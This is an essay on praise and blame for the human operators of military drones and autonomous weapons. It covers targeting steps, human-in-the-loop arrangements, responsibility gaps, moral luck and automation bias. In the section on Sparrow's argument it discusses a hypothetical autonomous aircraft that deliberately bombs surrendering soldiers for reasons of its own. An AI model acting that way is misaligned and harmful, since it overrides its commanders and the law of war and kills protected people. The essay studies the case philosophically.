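# Praise and Blame for the Human Operators of Military Drones and Autonomous Weapons

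## Drone oversight and the meaning of praise and blame

Software now controls part of what military drones and many other weapons do. It can steer an aircraft, pick a vehicle out of a video feed, suggest attacking it and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. A human operator (called an "overseer" in some studies) usually watches and may have the power to approve, change or stop what the system does. People who later ask who prevented or caused a death may therefore praise or blame the operator, sometimes for a decision that the operator had no real chance to make.

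Suppose a system proposes a strike on a vehicle on a road in a war zone. The operator can approve the strike or veto it. A veto is a decision to stop or refuse an action that the system or the command has proposed. The vehicle may be a lawful target or it may carry civilians, and the operator may be unable to tell which. Judging the operator also requires knowing who else has already looked at the vehicle, what the software contributed, and what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

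### From detection to damage assessment

US forces divide an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is informally called the "kill chain". The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the steps for air operations, and the Department of Defense (2018) listed the inputs and outputs of each step in its joint doctrine.

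In the "find" step, a sensor detects the vehicle, which at this point is only an "emerging target", something that merits a closer look. Staff may still drop it or put it on the no-strike list. If they keep it, they begin the "fix" step, in which they point cameras and other sensors at it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The main product of this step is positive identification, which the US Air Force treats as crucial to having a valid target. Analysts also estimate how long the vehicle will stay open to attack, which sets the pace for the later steps. Then they track it. If they lose sight of it, they may have to identify it again, since the vehicle that comes out from under a bridge may be a different one.

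Recommendation and approval both fall within the step called "target". Staff check the vehicle against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may use force). They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match weapons to the job and recommend an option. Someone with the authority then approves it. In the "engage" step, the weapon's operator has to receive and understand the order. Under the Department of Defense's joint doctrine, identification continues during the engagement in case a change affects the decision, so an approved strike can still be vetoed, at least on paper. In the "assess" step, sensors return to the spot, and analysts confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage.

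The word "approves" covers several arrangements here. For strikes that staff have planned in advance, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to engage once commanders have approved the mission. For unplanned strikes, US Air Force doctrine is to delegate that authority to whichever control post has the best information and a direct line to the operator, who may have to wait for clearance from someone else. Certain sensitive targets need a decision from above the joint force commander. The operator in the vehicle example might therefore have the final say, or might only be able to refuse a strike that others have already approved, and that difference matters a good deal in assigning blame.

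The manual also puts the steps in a neat order partly for convenience. In practice they overlap and repeat, and an armed drone can shorten the process because the aircraft that finds the vehicle can identify it almost at once and attack it without lengthy coordination. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes.

### Drones, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Software can enter the chain at any step, and three kinds of system give the operator quite different work.

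A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft that a person controls from somewhere else. Software may hold its course or help recognise objects on the ground, but a person still chooses the target and fires.

Military decision-support systems are software that filters and flags information, forecasts events such as enemy troop movements, or recommends actions, while a person formally decides, according to Blanchard and Bruun's report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). The systems do not fire weapons themselves. They are no longer experimental. *Deciding under algorithms*, a March 2026 analysis published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, places them in planning, in targeting and in evaluating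 the effects of attacks. According to Outlook India, Israel's military maintains that its data tools help analysts cross-reference information, that human analysts identify the targets and authorised officers approve them, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have been negotiating their own definition at the United Nations. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general profile of a target, so its user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, as do some guns that defend ships against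 incoming missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has picked, does not qualify. The ICRC also notes that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Autonomous weapons therefore normally have human operators, although the term may suggest otherwise.

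Suppose the software mistakes a minibus for a military truck. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in an autonomous weapon, the mistake leads directly to harm unless someone intervenes. With a decision-support system, the mistake kills no one unless a person acts on it. That is a reason to hold the person responsible, but it is weaker than it looks because, as Blanchard and Bruun warn, people may come to rely on the system so much that they passively approve whatever it recommends. They add that the line between the two kinds of system can blur, depending on how a force uses them.

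### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy usually describe the operator's position in relation to a "loop" of decision-making. A person *in* the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person *on* the loop may stop an action already under way. A person *out of* the loop has no part in the system's decisions once it is activated.

These are working terms, not universally agreed legal classes, as Outlook India cautions. The US directive on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses different terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon selects its own targets, but its design must let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't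 Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, roughly equates the semi-autonomous class with a person in the loop and the operator-supervised class with a person on the loop. These definitions may change, because a June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

Whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop changes what counts as a decision. If the operator in the vehicle example looks away for ten seconds, the strike goes ahead only if the operator is on the loop. An operator on the loop can therefore "approve" a strike by doing nothing, and an inquiry may then have trouble telling an operator who judged the strike to be right from one who was looking at another screen.

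Having an operator in the loop also leaves open how much a single approval covers. The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's commentary describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against one such formation, which scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time and hit something they should not have, it is unclear whether the original approval still applies, or whether the commander who gave it is accountable for the result.

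A drone's hardware does not by itself determine the operator's role. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the aircraft can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage, which puts that person in the loop. After an attack, outsiders may find it very hard to establish the facts. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya's civil war without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to perform the drone's precision strikes.

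When a weapon operates with no human in the loop, the last human decision is to launch it. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. Outlook India summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that people had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and on information from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If the finding is right, blame would obviously start with the people who chose the petrol station, even though they did not choose the tanks. In late August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts still knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

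Operators' work may shift further towards monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes unpublished US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine envisages a shift from systems in which a human starts the action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible for what happens. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the passage is better read as a plan than as current practice.

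Unarmed surveillance drones raise the same question, although the US directive does not cover them. Software may flag a man on a roof as possibly holding a rifle, and an operator watching the drone's video may confirm it. The operator has then found and identified the man for whoever acts next, whether another aircraft strikes the roof or police arrest him. If he was holding a broom, the operator supplied the mistaken reason for the strike or arrest, even though someone else carried it out.

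### Praise, blame, liability and duty

To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and to hold it against them. Blame may stay a private opinion, or it may take the form of anger, a reprimand or the end of a career. To praise someone is to credit them with having done well, for example through a medal or a kind word from a colleague. Legal liability is narrower. It exists where the law allows a court or another authority to punish someone or make them pay, and it depends on defined offences and proof. Blame and liability can easily occur separately. A government may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual did anything blameworthy, and an operator may behave callously without breaking any law.

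A person's duty is what the law, their orders or their job requires of them, whatever happens later. The Department of Defense directive obliges those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. An operator who approves a strike on a vehicle without looking at the screen has breached that duty, even if the vehicle turns out to be full of ammunition. It is less clear whether an operator earns praise merely for doing their duty. People do not usually commend a driver for stopping at a red light, though they might if stopping had been difficult.

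"Responsibility" has at least three meanings in this subject. Deserved responsibility is the praise or blame a person merits, given what they did, knew and could control. Philosophers ask in particular whether the person contributed to the outcome and whether they understood, or should have understood, the situation. Attributed responsibility is the praise or blame that other people or institutions assign. Felt responsibility is how responsible operators consider themselves.

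The praise or blame that operators deserve can differ greatly from what others give them and from what they feel. An operator has four seconds to check the software's label for a vehicle. The label is wrong, but she approves the strike, and a family dies. She may deserve rather little of the blame, yet newspapers may give her nearly all of it, and she may feel guilty for the rest of her life. Another operator approves every proposal without reading it. In his case the vehicle happens to hold enemy fighters, and his commander commends him. He feels little pride or guilt because he thinks the computer chose the target.

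Researchers can ask operators what they feel and measure whom observers blame, but neither result settles what anyone deserves. That requires an argument. If a survey finds that people blame an operator less when a machine recommended the strike, those people may have noticed something true about the operator's position, or they may be excusing a careless person.

### Four outcomes

The operator can approve or veto the strike, and the vehicle can be a lawful target or carry civilians, which gives four possible outcomes. For simplicity, suppose that a lawful target has no civilians in or near it, and that a vehicle carrying civilians has no military use. Real vehicles often have both a military use and civilians in or near them, and the law then requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

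| | The vehicle is a lawful target | The vehicle carries civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator approves** | Correct approval: the strike hits what it should | Wrongful approval: civilians die |
| **The operator vetoes** | Wrongful veto: a real threat drives on | Correct veto: civilians drive on |

"Correct" and "wrongful" describe only whether the decision fits the facts about the vehicle, not whether the operator chose well. An operator who checks everything possible can still make a wrongful approval, and one who decides by tossing a coin will sometimes make a correct veto.

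An operator who vetoed every strike would never wrongly approve one, but would be useless. By the Department of Defense directive's definition, reducing the risk of hitting the wrong target "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Under US Air Force doctrine, commanders should likewise weigh the dangers of a hurried attack against the danger of attacking too late, which could result in harm to their own forces or the loss of the target. A wrongful veto can lead to deaths, though these are harder to trace to the operator who refused the strike.

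A correct veto leaves no visible event, whereas the two approvals each leave a wreck and a damage report. The "assess" step in the Department of Defense's joint doctrine starts from an engagement, so assessors have nothing to examine when no strike takes place. The family in the vehicle gets home without knowing that anyone had considered killing them. A correct veto and a wrongful one also look the same from the drone while the vehicle keeps driving, and the operator may never find out which it was unless someone keeps watching the vehicle or stops it at a checkpoint.

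## When an operator deserves praise or blame

An operator deserves praise or blame for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood, or should have understood, what she was doing. She therefore does not automatically deserve blame for killing civilians by mistake, or praise for sparing them.

### Contribution, control and knowledge

The causal condition requires that a person's act or omission contributed to the outcome. On its own it rules out very few people, since the programmer who wrote the recognition software and the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft contribute to a strike, as does the operator who approves it. Philosophers therefore usually also require control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives control (or freedom) and an epistemic condition as the two standard requirements for both praise and blame.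 An operator whose veto button does nothing has no control over the strike, however closely she watches it.

The epistemic condition concerns what the person was aware of. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. To be directly to blame, he plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong and its possible consequences. Some philosophers add that he must believe he could act otherwise. For the operator in the vehicle example, this means knowing that her click releases a weapon at this vehicle, that the people inside may be civilians and would probably die, and that she could refuse. An operator who thinks she is in a training exercise is not aware that she is attacking anyone.

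Awareness need not amount to knowledge. The encyclopedia describes a poisoner who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real, and the victim dies. The poisoner had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know what he had bought, but he is no less to blame. Similarly, an operator who correctly believes that a vehicle is full of children cannot excuse herself by saying that the video was too blurred for her to be certain.

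More often, operators are unsure. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be to blame for doing something they suspect may be wrong, because uncertainty about harm calls for restraint. In war the restrained choice is not obvious, since a veto may also lead to deaths if the truck is carrying rockets. But the principle does count against an operator who has doubts and does not use two spare minutes to look again.

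Picek (2014), in *Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory*, applies the conditions of control and knowledge to drone operators in war zones. He argues that operators control whether the weapon fires, but that their knowledge depends on sensors and on what the chain of command tells them. He recognises two conventional excuses, compulsion and ignorance. Ignorance can excuse an operator completely if she was deceived or under extreme time pressure, but not at all if she was grossly negligent or deliberately avoided finding out. On his account, if a commander conceals that a wedding party is using the road so that the operator will approve the strike, the commander is responsible for the effects of concealing it.

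### The four outcomes of the vehicle example

A careful operator might zoom in, ask for a second camera angle and still wrongly approve a strike that kills a family hidden under a tarpaulin. She contributed to their deaths and could have vetoed the strike, but she does not deserve blame because she had no reasonable way of knowing that they were there. A colleague who approves the same strike without looking is careless, but looking would not have revealed the family. His carelessness therefore made no difference to them, and it seems more accurate to blame him for how he worked than for the deaths.

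An operator can also deserve blame for a correct approval. The philosophers Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman hold that blame depends on whether people believe they are doing wrong, not on whether the act is wrong. On this view, an operator who is convinced that the vehicle is full of refugees and approves the strike anyway is to blame even if the passengers turn out to be enemy soldiers. That seems right, although an investigator would probably never learn what the operator had believed.

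If an operator wrongly vetoes a strike on a vehicle and the fighters in it go on to shell a village, she contributes to the attack by failing to prevent it. Her failure counts only if the strike would have prevented the attack, so it matters little if the missile would have missed. Either way, the fighters are the main culprits. If she refused because she reasonably doubted who was in the vehicle, she deserves little blame, even though people died.

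An operator on the loop can also contribute to deaths by failing to stop a strike. Her failure differs from that of other people who didn't stop it because stopping it was her job and she was able to do it. If the stop control was broken or she had only half a second to use it, her inaction explains the deaths no more than a bystander's does. If she had a working control and enough time but no sign that anything was wrong, she contributed but has an excuse.

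When an operator correctly vetoes a strike, whether she deserves praise depends on her reason. She may have refused because she noticed a child's bicycle strapped to the vehicle's roof, or because her shift was ending and she did not want to do the paperwork. She deserves praise only in the first case, though the passengers survive in both.

### When ignorance is the operator's own fault

Ignorance does not fully excuse an operator who is to blame for being ignorant. Suppose an operator skips a briefing on the software's tendency to mistake minibuses for military trucks, then strikes a minibus that she sincerely believes is a truck. Skipping the briefing was what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they do later is wrong. The operator's blame for the strike comes from her decision to skip the briefing.

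Blame is hard to trace in this way because people often cannot foresee what the earlier choice will lead to. Manuel Vargas raised this objection, and Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that it loses much of its force on a closer look at what the epistemic condition requires. Whether blame can be traced depends largely on how specific the foresight must be. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey require a person to foresee exactly the kind of event that occurred, while others think it enough to foresee that someone might come to harm. The looser requirement fits the case of operators better. An operator who skips a briefing on how a targeting system fails cannot foresee the death of a particular family months later, but anyone can see that the briefing is meant to prevent such deaths.

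Zimmerman developed a more radical argument. Suppose an operator is to blame for her ignorance only because of an earlier act. Then she must either have understood that the earlier act was wrong or be to blame for not understanding it, in which case the blame traces back to a still earlier act. The chain can end only with an act she consciously believed was wrong. Philosophers who accept this conclusion are called volitionists. On their view, an operator who skipped the briefing because she assumed it was a formality, and never thought about it again, may be blameless for the strike.

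Most philosophers reject that result, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some hold that a belief in the back of one's mind is enough for blame, since otherwise people could escape it by not thinking about what they were doing. William FitzPatrick would blame a person whose ignorance comes from arrogance, laziness or a similar vice, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that volitionists define control too narrowly and proposes a definition based on a person's capacities. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) describes another rival to volitionism, attributionism, which holds that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

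Whether an operator deserves blame usually depends on whether she could and should have checked. Volitionists hold that she is blameworthy only if her failure traces back to a choice she knew was wrong. This has the awkward consequence that the less she thinks about her checks, the better her excuse becomes. A military can make the dispute over this view less pressing by telling operators exactly what to check and why, because an operator who then skips a check will usually know that she is doing wrong.

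### Matthias on learning machines

In the cases so far, someone could in principle have known better. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines nobody could have known better, and that there may then be no one to hold responsible for a harm.

He starts from the usual division of responsibility for machines, in which the operator is responsible for the consequences if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a person who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual matters because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and so control it.

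Sometimes no one is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, the technician is not to blame, and society bears the loss. Now suppose that the rover steers itself, learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that led to this, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on information it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. When a machine keeps changing its own rules during use, the manufacturer and the operator have too little knowledge and too little choice to control it. Blaming them would be unjust, and Matthias calls the resulting lack of anyone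 to blame a responsibility gap.

Putting a person in charge of the machine does not necessarily help. Matthias considers supervision impossible when a machine has information that its supervisor lacks, or when it works too fast for a person to control. An operator may be in that position when she watches software combine radar and heat readings that she cannot interpret herself.

Matthias's argument is weakest in its treatment of risk. He grants that a manufacturer may know how often a machine will err, but says this doesn't help assign responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against any particular error. But people do blame each other for taking known risks, as when they blame a drunk driver who could not have predicted whom he would hit. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. His argument also applies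 only to weapons that learn, and a landmine or a ship's defensive gun can be autonomous without learning anything. Kneer and Christen (2023) report in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that some later writers attribute the responsibility gap to software that is too complex or opaque to predict, whether or not it learns.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns this kind of gap into a case against using certain weapons at all. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

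1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, the people who programmed it cannot justly bear that responsibility.
3. The commander who ordered its use cannot justly bear it either.
4. Nor can the weapon.
5. Using such a weapon in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow supports his opening premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone being answerable for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He adds that the laws and principles of war have to apply to someone. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes such blameless deaths typical. He thinks part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that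 nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been, for example if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for the shells that go astray, so the commander seems a better candidate for blame. Sparrow argues, however, that if the weapon really chooses its own target, as a shell does not, its orders influence what it does but do not determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choice. He also thinks that holding the weapon itself responsible makes sense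 only if one can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

He compares the weapon to a child soldier. Children can make enough decisions of their own that the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to bear full responsibility.

An operator does not appear among the three candidates because nobody in the story has to approve the attack. Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for some time. He expects militaries to drop the requirement eventually, because people are too slow for some kinds of combat and because an enemy can jam or attack the link between a weapon and its operator. But he also describes a version of the problem in which a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot sees icons, chosen by software, that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow doubts that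 a pilot who fires on a mislabeled aircraft is responsible for the result. The operator in the vehicle example is in much the same position whenever she relies on the software's label. Whether the label excuses her depends on the points about ignorance above, and chiefly on whether she had a reasonable way to check it.

### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow has many critics. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects his argument as applied to drones, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, denies that fully autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

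One obvious reply is that the commander knew the weapon might go wrong and used it anyway. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he regards as similar to artillery. He thinks the comparison fails as autonomy increases, because the commander would then be answering for a choice that someone or something else made. This seems only partly right. The commander did not choose to bomb the soldiers, but she did choose to send an unpredictable weapon to a place where soldiers might surrender, and she can deserve blame for that. However, if she had good evidence that the weapon was safer than the alternatives and took every sensible precaution, she did nothing wrong by sending it and does not deserve blame. A human pilot who bombed the column against her orders would bear most of the blame, but the weapon cannot, so the gap in responsibility remains.

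*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) proposes that institutions divide responsibility in advance. In Smith's example, a drone clearing a room classifies a person as a combatant and kills them in a split second, before its commander can step in. He agrees that it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible. He would assign different consequences to different people instead of asking whether a given person is responsible. The company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and others might face criminal charges. To find a fair division, he would have people imagine choosing the rules without knowing whether they will be the executive, the politician or the young lieutenant who has to use the drone. Smith expects this to spread accountability well beyond the soldiers at the scene.

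In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a simpler scheme: a person of sufficiently high standing, perhaps a general, gives a "blank check" and accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

Both schemes could provide compensation and give powerful people a reason to be careful, but it is less clear that anyone would *deserve* blame under them. A guarantor who pays another person's debt has not borrowed irresponsibly. Sparrow had already objected that making the officer answer for the weapon risks punishing people for things they could not control. Consent weakens that objection, at least if the general was free to refuse, but a lieutenant who loses a promotion under Smith's rules may have had less choice. Still, Sparrow's own account of what an enemy is owed could allow Champagne and Tonkens's proposal. He asks that someone *accept* responsibility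 for the killing, or be capable of being held responsible for it. A general who signs in advance seems to accept it. If that is enough, the blank check meets Sparrow's requirement without making the general a wrongdoer.

Other critics accept that there may be gaps but do not think they matter much. Matthias's Mars rover shows that people already live with losses for which nobody is to blame. Kneer and Christen describe a "deflationist" position on which the benefits of a technology can outweigh the harm of such gaps. For instance, if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human pilots did, it would be strange to refuse it because nobody was to blame for the remaining deaths. Sparrow answers that a rare accident differs from a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible, and that people are owed more than a low death toll. How convincing this is depends on how much one values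 having someone answer for a death compared with preventing it. Few potential victims seem likely to accept a greater risk of death so that someone can be held responsible.

Gaps may also be rarer than Sparrow feared because, as the ICRC observed, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. That is only mildly reassuring, since people may look for someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap", and Kneer and Christen point out that it can lead people to blame a programmer, owner or user who took every precaution. An operator who was watching the screen would also be easy to blame.

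The remaining option is to blame the machine. *The Gradient's Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. Sparrow himself considers punishments such as docking a robot's wages, restraining it and destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we learned it was innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

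His inference from punishment to blame is questionable, since people can blame someone they cannot punish, such as a dead dictator. But the dictator understood what he was doing to others. Unless a targeting system has some grasp of why killing surrendering soldiers is wrong, it does not meet the epistemic condition, and "blaming" it amounts to saying that it caused the deaths.

### Praise and the achievement gap

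Philosophers have written much less about praise than about blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that the field typically concentrates on blame, and Picek uses "blame" to cover both in his discussion of drones. The formal conditions are the same, because an operator who saves a family by accident deserves no more credit than she would deserve blame for killing them by accident. The standard may still differ, since an operator need only fall short of what her job requires to deserve blame, but arguably has to exceed it to deserve praise.

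People disagree about what that extra might be. Personal risk is one candidate, and Picek mentions that soldiers objected to a proposed award for drone pilots because the pilots were so far from the battlefield. Effort is another, though it cannot be the whole answer. A new operator may stare at the screen for a minute before she notices the bicycle on the roof, while a veteran sees it at once because she has spent years learning to look. The veteran's veto is no less praiseworthy, and she would not deserve more credit if she switched off the zoom to make the job harder. Skill, practice and a willingness to make sacrifices all seem to count, and refusing a strike that an impatient colonel wants may take courage even when the facts are plain.

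Software can take over some of the work for which an operator would otherwise deserve credit. Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the result an "achievement gap", the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap. They argue that an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when the person's contribution was significant and not just lucky, and when the person committed more effort, time or training to it. Acting voluntarily normally adds to the achievement too. Automation tends to reduce both the contribution and the commitment. If the software detects the child, displays a warning and recommends a veto, the operator who clicks "veto" has saved a life, but she has done little more than anyone else in her position would have done.

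Their thesis was about ordinary workplaces, and it has drawn objections. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the idea of an achievement gap much less worrying, because the idea rests on several conceptual ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may cause some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. For operators, the weak claim is easier to defend, because a system that handles the easy vehicles may leave them with the hard ones, for which they can earn more credit.

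The software's advice also affects praise and blame in opposite directions. A clear and reliable warning that civilians are present makes a correct veto easier, so the operator deserves less praise for it, but ignoring the warning is worse than failing to notice civilians without one. When the software wrongly recommends a strike, refusing takes more independence and deserves more praise, while going along with it is easier to excuse. An operator with very good software may therefore earn little praise for deciding correctly and a good deal of blame for deciding wrongly, which may be discouraging but is not obviously unfair.

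### Two careless operators

Suppose two operators with the same training, time and reasons to check each approve a strike on a vehicle without looking at the video. The first operator's strike hits enemy fighters, while the second's kills an entire family. Many people would blame the second operator far more, although the cases differ only in who happened to be in the vehicle.

This is a case of moral luck, in which something outside a person's control seems to change what they deserve. It conflicts with what Kneer and Christen call the Control Principle, which ties blame to a person's control over their actions and the outcomes. In their example, a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem. If luck cannot make her blameworthy, it is hard to see why it should make one of two equally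 careless operators more blameworthy than the other. Picek's account of drones contains the same tension, since he says in one place that blame requires control over the action but not its outcome, and in another that it requires control over the outcome.

People may give luck less weight than one would expect when they judge how wrong an act was. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the United States about a farm manager called Jarvis who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Some read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others that Jarvis did not. In some versions a dry season left many local people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Both Jarvis's knowledge and the outcome affected how wrong people thought the action was, but knowledge accounted for more than ten times as much of the variation.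 The result fits the Control Principle fairly well, but each participant read only one version, so nobody compared a lucky Jarvis with an unlucky one.

It is most plausible to separate how much blame each operator deserves from what each is to blame for. The two were equally careless and deserve equally harsh criticism. The second is also to blame for the deaths of a family, while the first is not to blame for any civilian deaths, but this difference does not make the second a worse operator or a worse person. It makes sense for her to apologise to the relatives, and a state may reasonably owe them compensation that it does not owe to anyone in the first case.

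If that is right, a commander who disciplines the second operator is wrong to commend the first. The first operator's strike hit a lawful target, but he would have approved it just as readily if the vehicle had been full of children. He deserves the same reprimand, but he will probably not get it unless someone reviews successful strikes.

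## What an operator can see, know and stop

Whether an operator should have checked a target depends partly on whether she could have. A veto button is of little use to someone who has stopped noticing what is on the screen, cannot tell what it shows, or has lost contact with the aircraft. Automation causes or worsens several of these problems, and a military that installs it can usually foresee them.

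### Long hours with little to see

An operator may watch the same road for hours before a vehicle worth examining appears, and people are bad at staying alert that long. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force by having people watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and still disagree about whether it comes from boredom or from the strain of concentrating. A clock face is much duller than a drone's video, so Mackworth's figures don't give the error rate of a drone crew, but they show that attention can slip after only half an hour.

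An operator can also watch the screen and still lose track of what is going on. Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defines it, means noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. If software keeps the camera on a vehicle, the operator may see it stop at a warehouse without registering that it stopped at a clinic ten minutes earlier. If she were steering the camera herself, she would have to pay attention to both stops. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from doing the task to watching it, and people who had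 kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

Supervising several aircraft at once makes the problem worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes plans for a fighter pilot to manage up to five armed drones that fly alongside the jet. The pilot would give them standing instructions and step in when necessary, while also flying in combat. The director of Boeing's programme for such drones has acknowledged that their data could overload the pilot. Enemark worries that a pilot rushing through a list of suggested targets might not notice that the software had wrongly labelled a civilian aircraft a threat.

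### Unclear images and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Checking takes effort and the software is usually right, so she gradually stops doing it. A 2016 review found that people made more of these errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore find each mistake harder to catch when better software makes fewer of them.

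Poor images and short deadlines also make people more likely to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In each of ten rounds, participants gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. In the harder rounds, participants saw less of the aircraft and had seven seconds instead of ten. They changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in these rounds, whether the advice came from software or from a person.

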